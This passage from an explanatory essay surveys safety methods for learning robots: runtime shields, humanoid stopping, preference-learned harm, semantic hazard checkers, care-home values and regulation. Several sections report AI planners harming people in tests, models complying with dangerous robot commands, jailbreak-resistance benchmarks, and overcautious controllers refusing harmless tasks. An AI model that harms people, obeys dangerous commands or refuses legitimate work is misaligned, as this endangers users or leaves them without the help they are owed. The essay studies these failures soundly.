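for a distance e, with λ and ζ as tuning constants. Several hundred times a second, their program looks for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies this inequality and similar ones for the joints and motors. If the policy's command already satisfies them all, the program leaves it alone.

They tested this on a real Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy was trained under constraints. The policy alone broke a limit 10.04 times per second, mostly by commanding too much torque. With the filter, violations fell to 0.80 per second, all from joints moving too fast. This supports the claim that a policy trained under a limit still needs a runtime check. But the limits protected the robot's joints and kept its limbs from hitting one another, so the result provides little evidence about bystanders' safety.

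The experiment also showed two ways in which the mathematical guarantee can fail. The official model of the robot had its weight wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the total. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could and estimated the remaining error while the robot moved. With such an error, the proof guarantees only that the robot stays close to the safe states, and how close depends on the size of the error. The limits can also conflict, so no command satisfies all of them. On simulated uneven ground, this happened in about 5% of runs with one version of the filter and 11% with another. The program then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's command with a cap on torque, and the guarantee lapsed in both cases.

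### ATACOM: offering the learner only safe actions

The shields described so far let the policy propose any action and then correct it. ATACOM, which stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes the set of actions the policy can choose from. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, compares this to a point that can't leave a sphere because it moves only along the surface.

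ATACOM builds such a surface from a limit by adding a variable for the remaining margin. For a minimum gap of 0.2 metres, the margin μ is the gap minus 0.2, and the equation "gap − 0.2 − μ = 0" describes the surface. The policy picks a direction along this surface. ATACOM scales the rate at which the margin can change by a factor that shrinks to zero as the margin does, so the same policy output moves the arm freely far from the limit and hardly at all next to it. A correction term pulls the robot back if small errors accumulate. The policy learns with this translation in place and keeps using it after training.

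The shrinking factor also slows movements away from the limit, so a robot that has come close to a person backs away slowly. Magliano and colleagues fixed this by ignoring any limit that the chosen action would move away from, which made learning faster in simulation.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, tested ATACOM on a task much like the tea handover. A wheeled TIAGo++ robot had to carry a cup upright to a target while a person worked at the same table. They extended the method so that it first compensates for the person's movement and then applies the policy's choice. They trained the robot in simulation with recorded human motion. It still collided about 9 times on average over 2 million steps, which is few for a robot learning from scratch.

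In the real trials, the person was told to ignore the robot while looking at a phone and reaching for things on the table. The cup held granulated sugar instead of water. The robot completed 24 of 25 deliveries and never touched the person, and its closest distance to them averaged about 0.19 metres. Twenty-five trials without a collision are encouraging, but this result would also be fairly likely if the true collision rate were several percent. It only rules out rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence.

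The case for ATACOM therefore has to rest on its mathematics, which has gaps. The method requires the distance from each part of the arm to a moving human body. Liu and colleagues get that distance from a neural network, so an error in the network becomes an error in the limit. The developers also acknowledge in Robohub that ATACOM makes each step safe but doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe. Their example is a prey animal that avoids every predator individually until the pack has surrounded it. Two people who reach across a table from opposite sides could accidentally trap a robot arm in the same way.

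### How much speed the check costs

A shield that stops the robot whenever somebody comes near lets it get little done and gives owners a reason to switch the shield off. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless stops to crude predictions of how people move. Standard filters assume that a person keeps moving at a constant velocity. The paper's barrier function also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot would get while the robot brakes.

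The best evidence on how much caution slows a robot comes from the SARA shield experiments. Six participants each did five three-minute tasks within the robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks, solving a puzzle and driving screws, which gave 30 recordings of their movements. Thumm and colleagues then simulated a robot moving objects between two points on the same table under different safety methods. Efficiency is how much of its path the robot covered compared with a robot that had no shield. The figures below are for a blunt gripper.

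| Safety method | Efficiency | Provably safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | no |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | yes |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | no |
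| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

The complaint about caution is fair for the fixed stop zone, which left the robot idle more than 90% of the time. It is much weaker for SARA shield, which reduced the robot's output by about 7%. Moving slowly all the time reduced output far more and still failed the safety criterion, because a sharp tool can injure someone even at 0.25 metres per second. About 10 percentage points of SARA shield's efficiency came from distinguishing clamped from free contact.

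The participants made these recordings beside a robot that was switched off or standing still, and they might have moved differently beside a working one. A trial on a real Schunk arm suggests that this matters little for efficiency. With a person working within reach of the moving arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7% efficiency, and stopping at the last moment achieved 55.9%. However, both experiments used a fixed back-and-forth path, and neither used a learned policy. The person and the robot also had separate jobs. In a handover, the robot has to stay close to a hand, where the limits are strictest, so it would probably lose more speed.

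A shield can also help the policy learn. In Thumm and Althoff's simulations, which used recorded human motion, the shielded learner performed better than the unshielded one because collisions no longer cut its episodes short.

### Whether the energy limits hold on a real arm

To test whether the shield limits contact force as intended, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of the human body. They tested four tool shapes with the device set to imitate the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest and face, five times for each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit.

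The test covered only the last part of the process. The researchers entered the body part's position manually and made sure that the shield detected a clamped contact, so the result does not show how well the system finds a real hand. The result also applies only to the first impact. A simple separate routine that used a force sensor on the tool released the pressure within a tenth of a second, and SARA shield needs such a routine to protect a person who remains trapped.

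To test free contact, the researchers had the arm hit a pendulum of varying weight at five energy settings, and calculated the impact energy from the height of the swing. The calculated energy never exceeded the setting. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the swing measures only the energy the pendulum received, which can be less than the robot had. At the higher speeds, the pendulum received much less energy than the setting allowed, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the impact absorbed some of it.

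### What the proof assumes about people

The proof that SARA shield is safe holds if the system measures the person's position to within a fixed error, no part of the person's body approaches faster than a fixed speed, and the robot can stop and remain safe.

The experiments met the condition on position with a motion-tracking system of the kind that film studios use. A home robot would have to use ordinary cameras, which take away some privacy and cannot see hands behind cups and blankets. Thumm, Frei and colleagues tested whether cameras could be good enough. Their software estimates the body's pose from two images, predicts its next movements and surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere. They used earlier recordings to set the size of the spheres so that each would contain the true position of its joint 99.99% of the time. A separate monitor rejects images unlike those the software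 was trained on.

They then placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four of these placements led to a collision that the shield had approved. From this they calculated an upper bound of 9.5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which only just meets performance level d. The result is impressive for cameras, but the conditions are narrow. The test movements came from one person, who was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, and frequent handovers could increase that time. The method also assumes that only one person is present, which would not hold during a carer's visit. The researchers call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for certification, which also requires features their system lacks, such as backup hardware.

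The same study illustrates the problem with the condition on speed. The researchers assumed a maximum of 2.0 metres per second and removed all faster test movements. Thumm and Althoff had also used 2.0, whereas the SARA shield experiments used 1.6, although all three cite the same international standard. In the 0.25 seconds that the tea robot needs to stop, a hand covers 0.4 metres at the lower speed and 0.5 metres at the higher one. If the woman snatches at a falling cup at 3 metres per second, her hand covers 0.75 metres, and the shield may have approved a movement that hits it.

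SARA shield also assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so it counts only the robot's energy. This assumption matters more in a care home than in a factory. It fails when someone stumbles and falls onto the arm, which the shield would have classed as safe because it was slow or stationary.

The proof also covers only the robot's body, not what it carries. In Thumm and Althoff's version, the robot brakes as hard as the manufacturer permits. If it is carrying an open cup of hot tea, a stop that prevents a collision could spill the tea and scald someone. Engineers could require gentler braking, but the arm would then take longer to stop and have to keep further away from people.

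### Robots that fall when they stop

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the shield from arms to other robots. Its version of the induction requires a state that the robot can reach from anywhere and in which it stays safe indefinitely. For an arm bolted to a table, that state is a standstill. A walking robot has no such simple state because it has to keep balancing to stand.

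An ordinary machine becomes harmless when someone cuts the power, but a humanoid falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The researchers, who work at Siemens, set up a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. If anyone crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop, the parts that detect the problem and issue the command fail dangerously about 6 times per billion hours. The researchers could not give a failure rate for the humanoid's response to the command, because that response depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating.

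This undermines the main argument for a shield. A separate system was meant to avoid relying on a controller that nobody can verify, but a humanoid can stop safely only if its balancing controller works. When Muraccioli and colleagues ordered a simulated humanoid to walk fast, the filter eliminated every violation of the joint and collision limits, but every run ended in a fall, typically after about three seconds. Such a fall could hurt a person standing next to the robot, even though the run counts as free of violations.

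A partial remedy is to stop earlier. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could come to a safe standstill from its current state. If a safe stop looks doubtful, the robot stops while it still can. On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but raised a false alarm in 30% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. In simulation, a more cautious setting caught 99.4% of the dangerous states but raised false alarms in 38% of the safe ones. When the simulated floor had more grip than in the network's training, the detection rate at the normal setting dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%, and a carpet might have the same effect.

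Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of safety integrity level 2, a grade in the industrial standards. This claim is too strong because the figure comes from simulation, and the real robot did worse. Three of them also worked on the later Siemens study, which describes the monitor as offering probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee.

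For now, the strongest proofs apply to robots that can stand still without having to balance. They could still apply to a tea robot with two arms and a humanlike torso if it moved on a stable wheeled base, as Liu and colleagues' robot does. It could not climb stairs, but it could brake beside the armchair without falling on the woman.

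## The third view: learn from people what counts as harm

A shield that checks only distance, speed and force would let the tea robot carry an open cup over a grandchild asleep on the rug, as long as the arm stayed far enough above her. Most adults would stop the robot at once. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot arm follows a collision-free path but puts an electronic device in water.

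One argument for learning limits from people is that nobody can list every dangerous combination of ordinary things in advance. An engineer could add a rule about hot drinks and children, but the next home might have a cat that sleeps in the laundry basket, or a visitor with a peanut allergy. People recognise many of these dangers on sight, including some they could never have written down. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that even experts often cannot state the limits they follow. People can also report harms that no sensor detects, such as humiliation.

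### A framework in three stages

Gu and colleagues propose a human-centred framework with three stages. In safe exploration, the robot explores a new environment while people guard it against dangerous mistakes, as parents do with an infant. In safety value alignment, it learns from people's feedback what they count as harm. In safe collaboration, it works with them towards a shared goal.

The robot and the person have to keep each other informed throughout. The tea robot would ask the woman in the armchair when it was unsure, and it might hesitate visibly to show her its uncertainty. Gu and colleagues expect such questions to take less labour than constant supervision. Their paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. They also found little evidence for the third stage. In one packaging study they cite, the researchers never tested the robot's policy in the real world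 or with new people.

### Comparing two behaviours

Most of the work belongs to the second stage. One method is to show people two handovers and ask which they would mind more, which is easier than asking them to put a number on harm. The usual way to turn the answers into costs is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A is worse than B) = e^c(A) / (e^c(A) + e^c(B)),

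where c(A) and c(B) are the costs of the two behaviours. Training adjusts a neural network that predicts these costs until the probabilities fit people's answers as well as possible.

Suppose 80 out of 100 people say that an approach from behind is worse than one from the front. The difference in cost is then ln(80/20) = 1.39. If 60 out of 100 say that an approach from the side is worse than one from the front, the difference for that pair is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The cost of approaching from behind is therefore 0.98 higher than that of approaching from the side, and the model predicts that 73 out of 100 people would call it worse, although nobody has compared the two.

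The formula uses only differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore rank behaviours, but they can't establish which ones are acceptable. Engineers have to ask separately where to set the limit that a constrained Markov decision process needs. The formula also treats agreement as severity. If 99 of 100 people would rather receive the cup handle first, the difference in cost is ln 99 = 4.6, over three times the difference between approaching from behind and from the front. But the handle is a small matter compared with an approach from behind, which could frighten someone badly.

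### Acting as people expect

Comparisons can also teach a robot what people expect it to do. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, call behaviour explicable if it matches the user's expectations. Their method builds on earlier work that showed people pairs of behaviours, asked which one they expected, and turned the answers into a score u. It then solves

maximise J_u(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_C(π) ≤ d.

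The task reward, J_R, now only has to reach a minimum d₀, and the safety cost, J_C, must still stay within its limit. Within those bounds, the robot does what people expect as far as possible. The researchers solved the problem with a version of constrained policy optimisation that handles two limits at once.

In the first simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal past fragile vases and hazardous areas, and the imagined user knew only about the vases. Robots that followed the user's expectations without a safety limit drove through the hazardous areas. Robots trained with the new method avoided those areas and also kept well away from the vases. In the second task, the user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way. A robot trained only for its own task pressed neither button, and a robot trained only on the user's expectations pressed both but did its own task poorly. The robot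 trained with the new method pressed one button. All three robots obeyed a safety limit.

The researchers also had a real robot arm set a table. The user expected the arm to put a cup close to him, but a glass (in the experiment, an empty plastic bottle) stood in the way. When the arm simply did what he expected, it knocked the glass over. With the new method, it pushed the glass gently aside and then put the cup where he wanted it. With an older method that had the same safety limit, it lifted the glass out of the way first, which took more movements.

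Hanni and colleagues assumed the user's expectations in all three tests instead of collecting them. The results support the optimisation, but they don't show that a robot can find out what a real person expects.

### Inferring limits from safe demonstrations

Another way to learn a limit is to watch people do the task safely. If a carer always carries tea around the rug, although walking across it would be quicker, she is giving up time to avoid something. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits that would explain such choices. Several sets of limits can usually explain the same demonstrations, so Papadopoulos and Vouros don't try to identify the actual limits. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, teaches the robot to stay close to situations the demonstrators visited.

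A classifier estimates φ, the probability that the robot's current state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The robot's reward is then a mixture,

R = φ r + (1 − φ) ln φ,

where r is the ordinary reward for the task. If r is 1, the robot earns 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9 and loses 1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. It therefore gains by returning to familiar situations. Training also penalises the robot for valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one, so that a large reward is less likely to lure it into unknown territory.

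The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task from people steering by keyboard. The robot never received the safety costs. The baseline was the same underlying algorithm, trained only to maximize reward.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Reward alone: reward / cost | People: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 5.27 / 34.2 | 27.47 / 49.2 | 11.39 / 0 |
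| Circle inside a boundary | 27.06 / 29.3 | 58.81 / 392.2 | 24.28 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.81 / 70.1 | 19.49 / 299.3 | 14.11 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.62 / 57.2 | 1.50 / 245.4 | 7.46 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92%, but it gave up much of the reward. It did not always beat other methods that learn from demonstrations. On the circling task, VICRL brought the cost down to 5.5 for nearly the same reward. People incurred no cost on any task, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. The robot had learned some of their caution, but not the skill that let them be cautious without losing so much reward.

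### Recognising hazards by their meaning

A robot that learned from comparisons or demonstrations would probably miss the danger of tea above a sleeping child unless the examples included something similar. Models trained on large collections of images and text have wider knowledge.

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with written rules in a system called NEUPRO. An expert might write that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding a sharp object close to a person. Software finds the objects in a camera image, and a neural network estimates how likely each part of the rule is to be true. If the network gives 0.9 for "holding scissors" and 0.8 for "close to a person", and the system classes scissors as sharp, the scene's score for being unsafe is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. During training, the system uses errors in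 the final score to correct the estimates for the parts. The network can then reuse what it has learned about "close to" in other rules, and an engineer can see which parts led to a given score.

NEUPRO correctly judged 92% of photographs of a real robot, which covered seven kinds of hazard. The better of two general vision-language models scored 55%, with or without the rules in its instructions. Both models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about how the strongest models would perform. Classifiers trained for one hazard each scored 79% to 98%.

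In another test, the right answer depended on the object. A hard object, such as a cup, is unsafe above a laptop, but a towel in the same place is fine. NEUPRO got every case right. Without the rules, the 9-billion-parameter model got 96% of the soft objects right and none of the hard ones, because it labeled almost everything safe.

NEUPRO evaluates single still images, so it cannot predict that a cup now over the table will be over the child in two seconds. It also misses any hazard that the experts left out of the rules, and it has not yet controlled a robot.

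LEASH, the system of Zhu and colleagues, does control robots, specifically those whose movements a general-purpose AI model plans step by step. The planner receives a written safety policy, and a second, faster model uses the same policy and the camera images to check the plan at three gates. The first gate checks the whole task, the second checks each action, and the third checks operations that may be irreversible, at present only opening the gripper and pouring. If the second or third gate blocks a step, the planner has to find another way or give up.

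The researchers built a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. In another, the user asks the robot for a pan that has been heating since an earlier instruction. Harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The table gives the percentage of runs with harm, first without LEASH and then with it.

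| Planner | Simulated tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0 | 15.4 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.5 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8 | 15.4 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 23.1 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 76.9 → 38.5 |

LEASH also raised the share of tasks completed safely for every planner. The simulated results are good evidence that it helps. The results on the real arm are weaker evidence, because 13 runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 21%. The planners without LEASH also lacked the written policy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gates from the effect of telling the planner the rules.

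With LEASH, four of the planners safely completed 11 of the 13 real tasks. They failed at moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. On these tasks the robots mostly declined or never started, although two of the same planners rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Not acting is safer than a clumsy attempt, but a robot that tends not to act near hands would be little use for serving tea.

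### Knowing about a danger and avoiding it

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90% on the part of the first version based on hospital injury reports, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added videos and questions about the limits of particular robot bodies. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, models did worse on ASIMOV-2.0 with video than with text, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and small models that run on the robot scored below large ones in data centres. A family that wants its camera images to stay in the house may therefore get a robot that is worse at recognising danger.

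Two additions followed in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for it. The newest, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November and tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That resistance evidently doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, since the same model caused harm in 9% of the simulated RoboRisk runs without LEASH, and none of that harm came from a hidden instruction.

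Good answers to written questions don't guarantee safe behaviour either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results don't show how often such failures would happen in everyday use.

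### What people's judgements can leave out

Demonstrations show what someone avoided but not why. The carer might walk around the rug because the child sleeps there, because the edge once tripped her, or out of habit. If the child is the reason, a robot that learns only to avoid the rug would still carry tea over the child when she fell asleep on the sofa. And if the woman fell on the rug, a robot that treats unfamiliar places as dangerous might not go to her. Asking the carer why she avoids the rug would help, and written rules like NEUPRO's can record her reason, but some people can't explain what they do.

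Comparisons can mislead outside the situations that people compared. Suppose volunteers watch handovers at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second and prefer the faster ones because the slow ones are tedious. A network could learn that faster is always better and rate a handover at 1.5 metres per second as the least harmful. Training the robot makes this worse because it searches for behaviour with low predicted harm, including behaviour for which the prediction is wrong. New comparisons can correct the error, but Gu and colleagues cite evidence that people's feedback depends on how the robot currently behaves. A movement that seemed gentle compared with a clumsy robot's other attempts may seem rough once the robot has improved.

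The people who answer may also not be the people who are harmed. A daughter who buys the robot may want it to fetch everything so that her mother doesn't fall, while her mother would rather keep walking to the kitchen. Pooling answers doesn't solve this. If nine of ten residents prefer a quick approach from behind and the tenth is deaf and finds it terrifying, the Bradley–Terry model gives that approach a cost ln 9 ≈ 2.2 lower than the alternative. Separate costs for each person would protect the deaf resident, but the robot would need to recognise her and collect enough answers from her. Ye and colleagues instead leave the choice of rules to the responsible institution. That makes it clear who is accountable, but a care home's managers are not the residents who would be harmed.

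### Learned limits on top of fixed ones

The best reply to these objections is to let people's judgements add restrictions but not remove any. Engineers set fixed limits on force and speed, and the robot may act only within both those limits and the learned ones. The network that preferred 1.5 metres per second could then do much less damage, because the fixed speed limit would still apply. Hanni and colleagues similarly keep the safety limit separate from the user's expectations.

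Tests of refusals also support fixed limits. In RoboHarm, a benchmark from September 2026, researchers asked three AI models to carry out deliberately dangerous tasks with real robot arms. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The article concludes that the machines need hard limits.

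When the two kinds of limit are combined, the learned limit can only forbid, so it may forbid too much. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, on 13 simulated tasks. It caused no harm but safely completed only 28% of the runs. For example, it would not put down a plate after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. The combination also prevents the woman from relaxing a fixed limit she finds too strict, for instance if she wants a firmer grip when the robot helps her up.

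The two layers also rest on different kinds of evidence. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and warn that making one layer safer does not make the whole robot safe. A fixed limit on force can be proven to hold under stated assumptions. In the example of the tea above the sleeping child, the robot has only the learned layer, which is supported only by test scores.

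## The fourth view: restrict where and how the robot is used

Suppose a care home buys the tea robot and then cancels the carer's afternoon visit, because the robot now brings the drinks. The robot never scalds or startles anyone. But the woman in the armchair used to chat with the carer over tea, and now she talks to nobody between lunch and supper. The manager caused this harm by cancelling the visit, and no limit on how the robot moves would prevent it.

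Training limits, shields and learned limits all govern what a robot does once it is deployed, but not whether it should be deployed, whom it serves or who controls it. People who favour restrictions on use argue that some harms come from those decisions and so have to be addressed outside the software.

Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) pointed to a harm that no test of a robot's policy would detect, which is unequal access to robots. One participant saw no ethical problem with a robot that delivers supplies as long as it treats each person equally, and engineers can test a policy for that. But a robot could pass that test by treating everyone on its corridor equally, even if the next corridor had no robot.

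Who controls the robot also matters. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed a fictional robot teddy bear that tells stories and lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. A child might tell the bear a secret without realising that her parents can hear. The bear may behave the same way whether or not they are listening, so the harm depends on who is listening through it. Winfield and Winkle also expected parents to rely too heavily on the child-minding function, and concluded that the designers should probably remove it.

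### What people in a nursing home wanted

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Vivienne Jia Zhong and Theresa Schmiedel asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would fetch residents for therapy. Five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders took part. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked open questions about each of the robot's six tasks, such as finding the resident, reminding her of the appointment and walking with her. They then showed each person 14 cards, each naming a value such as privacy or calmness, and asked which three mattered most for each task. They also held two focus groups and demonstrated a real robot to the residents' group.

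Participants chose every value on the cards at least once, and the researchers identified eight more from what people said. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, while autonomy came up much less. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because safety matters at every step of the walk, while autonomy matters mainly when a resident doesn't want to go. In that case, every group thought her decision should stand.

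The groups disagreed about what should happen before and after such a decision, and about who should know what.

| Question | Residents | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| What if she refuses therapy? | Her decision stands | The robot should try to persuade her first |
| May she walk back alone? | She should have the choice | Caregivers worried that some residents can't judge the danger |
| What may the robot know about her? | Her hobbies and past jobs are fine | All three relatives opposed giving it family information |
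| Who learns what she tells it? | One resident expected complete confidentiality | Caregivers wanted to hear about her physical and mental condition |
| What does respect mean? | Recognising her rights | Two relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, politely |

Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should let a resident walk back alone but alert the staff, and that it should ask for her consent before passing on health information. Both are sensible, but an alert helps only if a carer is free to come. A home that bought the robot because it was short of staff may have nobody to send. The same software could therefore be safe in one home and unsafe in another, which supports the case for restricting where people use it.

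The study covered five residents from one home, so it can show that these disagreements exist but not how common they are. Zhong and Schmiedel also warn that people elsewhere may set different priorities.

### Looking for ethical hazards in advance

A care home could look for such harms before the robot arrives. Safety engineers already do this for injuries by listing the hazards, judging how likely and how serious each one is, and deciding what to do about it. In 2016 BSI, the British standards body, published BS 8611, a guide that extends this procedure to ethical harm, meaning anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. That edition listed 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy. The current edition, *BS 8611:2023*, covers a robot's whole life cycle.

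In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) use guide words to help people think of hazards. They take one of the robot's functions and ask what would happen if the user got more or less of it than she expected, or if it came early, late or never, or did the opposite. They tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot. One assumed function was to offer a video call with a relative when the user's behaviour and facial expression suggested she was lonely. For "more", they imagined Ari offering calls too often. The user might lose the ability to set up calls herself or come to prefer Ari's company. If Ari misread her face, she might start to doubt her own feelings.

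The exercise produced 21 entries, although several hazards, such as loss of privacy, appear more than once. Two hazards were missing from BS 8611: losing confidence in one's own feelings, and a change in what socialising means to someone, because Ari presents it as a remedy for a bad mood. The five researchers were the only participants, so the trial shows that the method generates ideas, but not that it finds what residents would mind.

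Applied to the tea robot, the word "more" leads to a row like this:

| Hazard | Affected person | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brings every drink, so she stops walking to the kitchen | The woman in the armchair | High: weaker legs make a fall more likely, and she may not regain the strength | The robot brings tea only in the evening. At other times it carries the cup while she walks. A carer times her walk every month |

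Tests of single handovers would miss this hazard, because each handover goes well and the harm builds up over months. Engineers could program a cap on deliveries, but someone who knows her has to set it, because a cap that keeps her active before a hip operation could leave her thirsty after it.

The severity rating is a judgement, and people could reasonably disagree about it. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as excessive trust. They advise designers to consult a wide range of users, along with psychologists or social scientists, instead of relying on their own judgement.

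*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the first edition, quotes a useful benchmark, which is that a robot's ethical risk should not be higher than that of a person doing the same thing. A carer who brought every cup would also weaken the woman's legs, but carers have other residents to look after, and a carer would probably ask her to come along to the kitchen. The robot, however, could keep bringing every cup for years.

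The article also explains that BS 8611 offers only guidance, so manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it. Families therefore can't rely on a BS 8611 label when choosing a robot.

### What standards and laws cover

Most of the standards and laws that apply to robots, or soon will, deal mainly with injury.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611:2023 | Published, guidance only | Social harm and privacy |
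| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Published | Injury |
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft as of mid-2026 | Injury |
| ISO 13482, for service robots | Published | Injury |
| China's plan for humanoid standards | Draft, with comments due by 23 September | Safety and social harm |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Injury |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Injury and violations of fundamental rights |
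| EU data-protection law | Applies now | Privacy |

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, now includes requirements for robots that work beside people, such as limits on contact, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). These requirements used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. They concern robots intended for "collaborative applications", and the application matters because the same arm can be harmless with a sponge but dangerous with a knife. The standard also covers cybersecurity, but only where it affects safety, so it would not cover a stolen camera feed that physically endangers nobody.

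ISO 25785-1 covers robots that may fall over when they lose power, as humanoids do. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. In January 2026, European standards bodies began a project to adopt it, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. For homes, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots and hazards such as their movements and wrong decisions, but not ethical hazards, as *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes. The tea robot could meet this standard even if it made the woman lonely or dependent.

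China's industry ministry has proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 (People's Daily, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The draft calls for standards on ethics, social-impact assessment, testing and safety. A good social-impact assessment would cover the cancelled afternoon visit. But this is a plan to write standards, so it sets no requirements for robots on sale today.

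The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

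Even then, the requirements may not apply to the tea robot. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if two conditions hold, according to a UK government memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The AI must have a safety function or be able to endanger people or property if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that the Machinery Regulation singles out for outside assessment. A policy that can scald someone seems to meet the first condition, but the robot may not meet the second. The UK government expects few machines to qualify at present.

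A function like Ari's might also come under the AI Act as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A robot that inferred loneliness from someone's face would then probably have to meet the rules that apply from December 2027. For personal data in general, the Act defers to existing data-protection law, which would also be the source of any duty to collect less data.

### Robots that keep learning after approval

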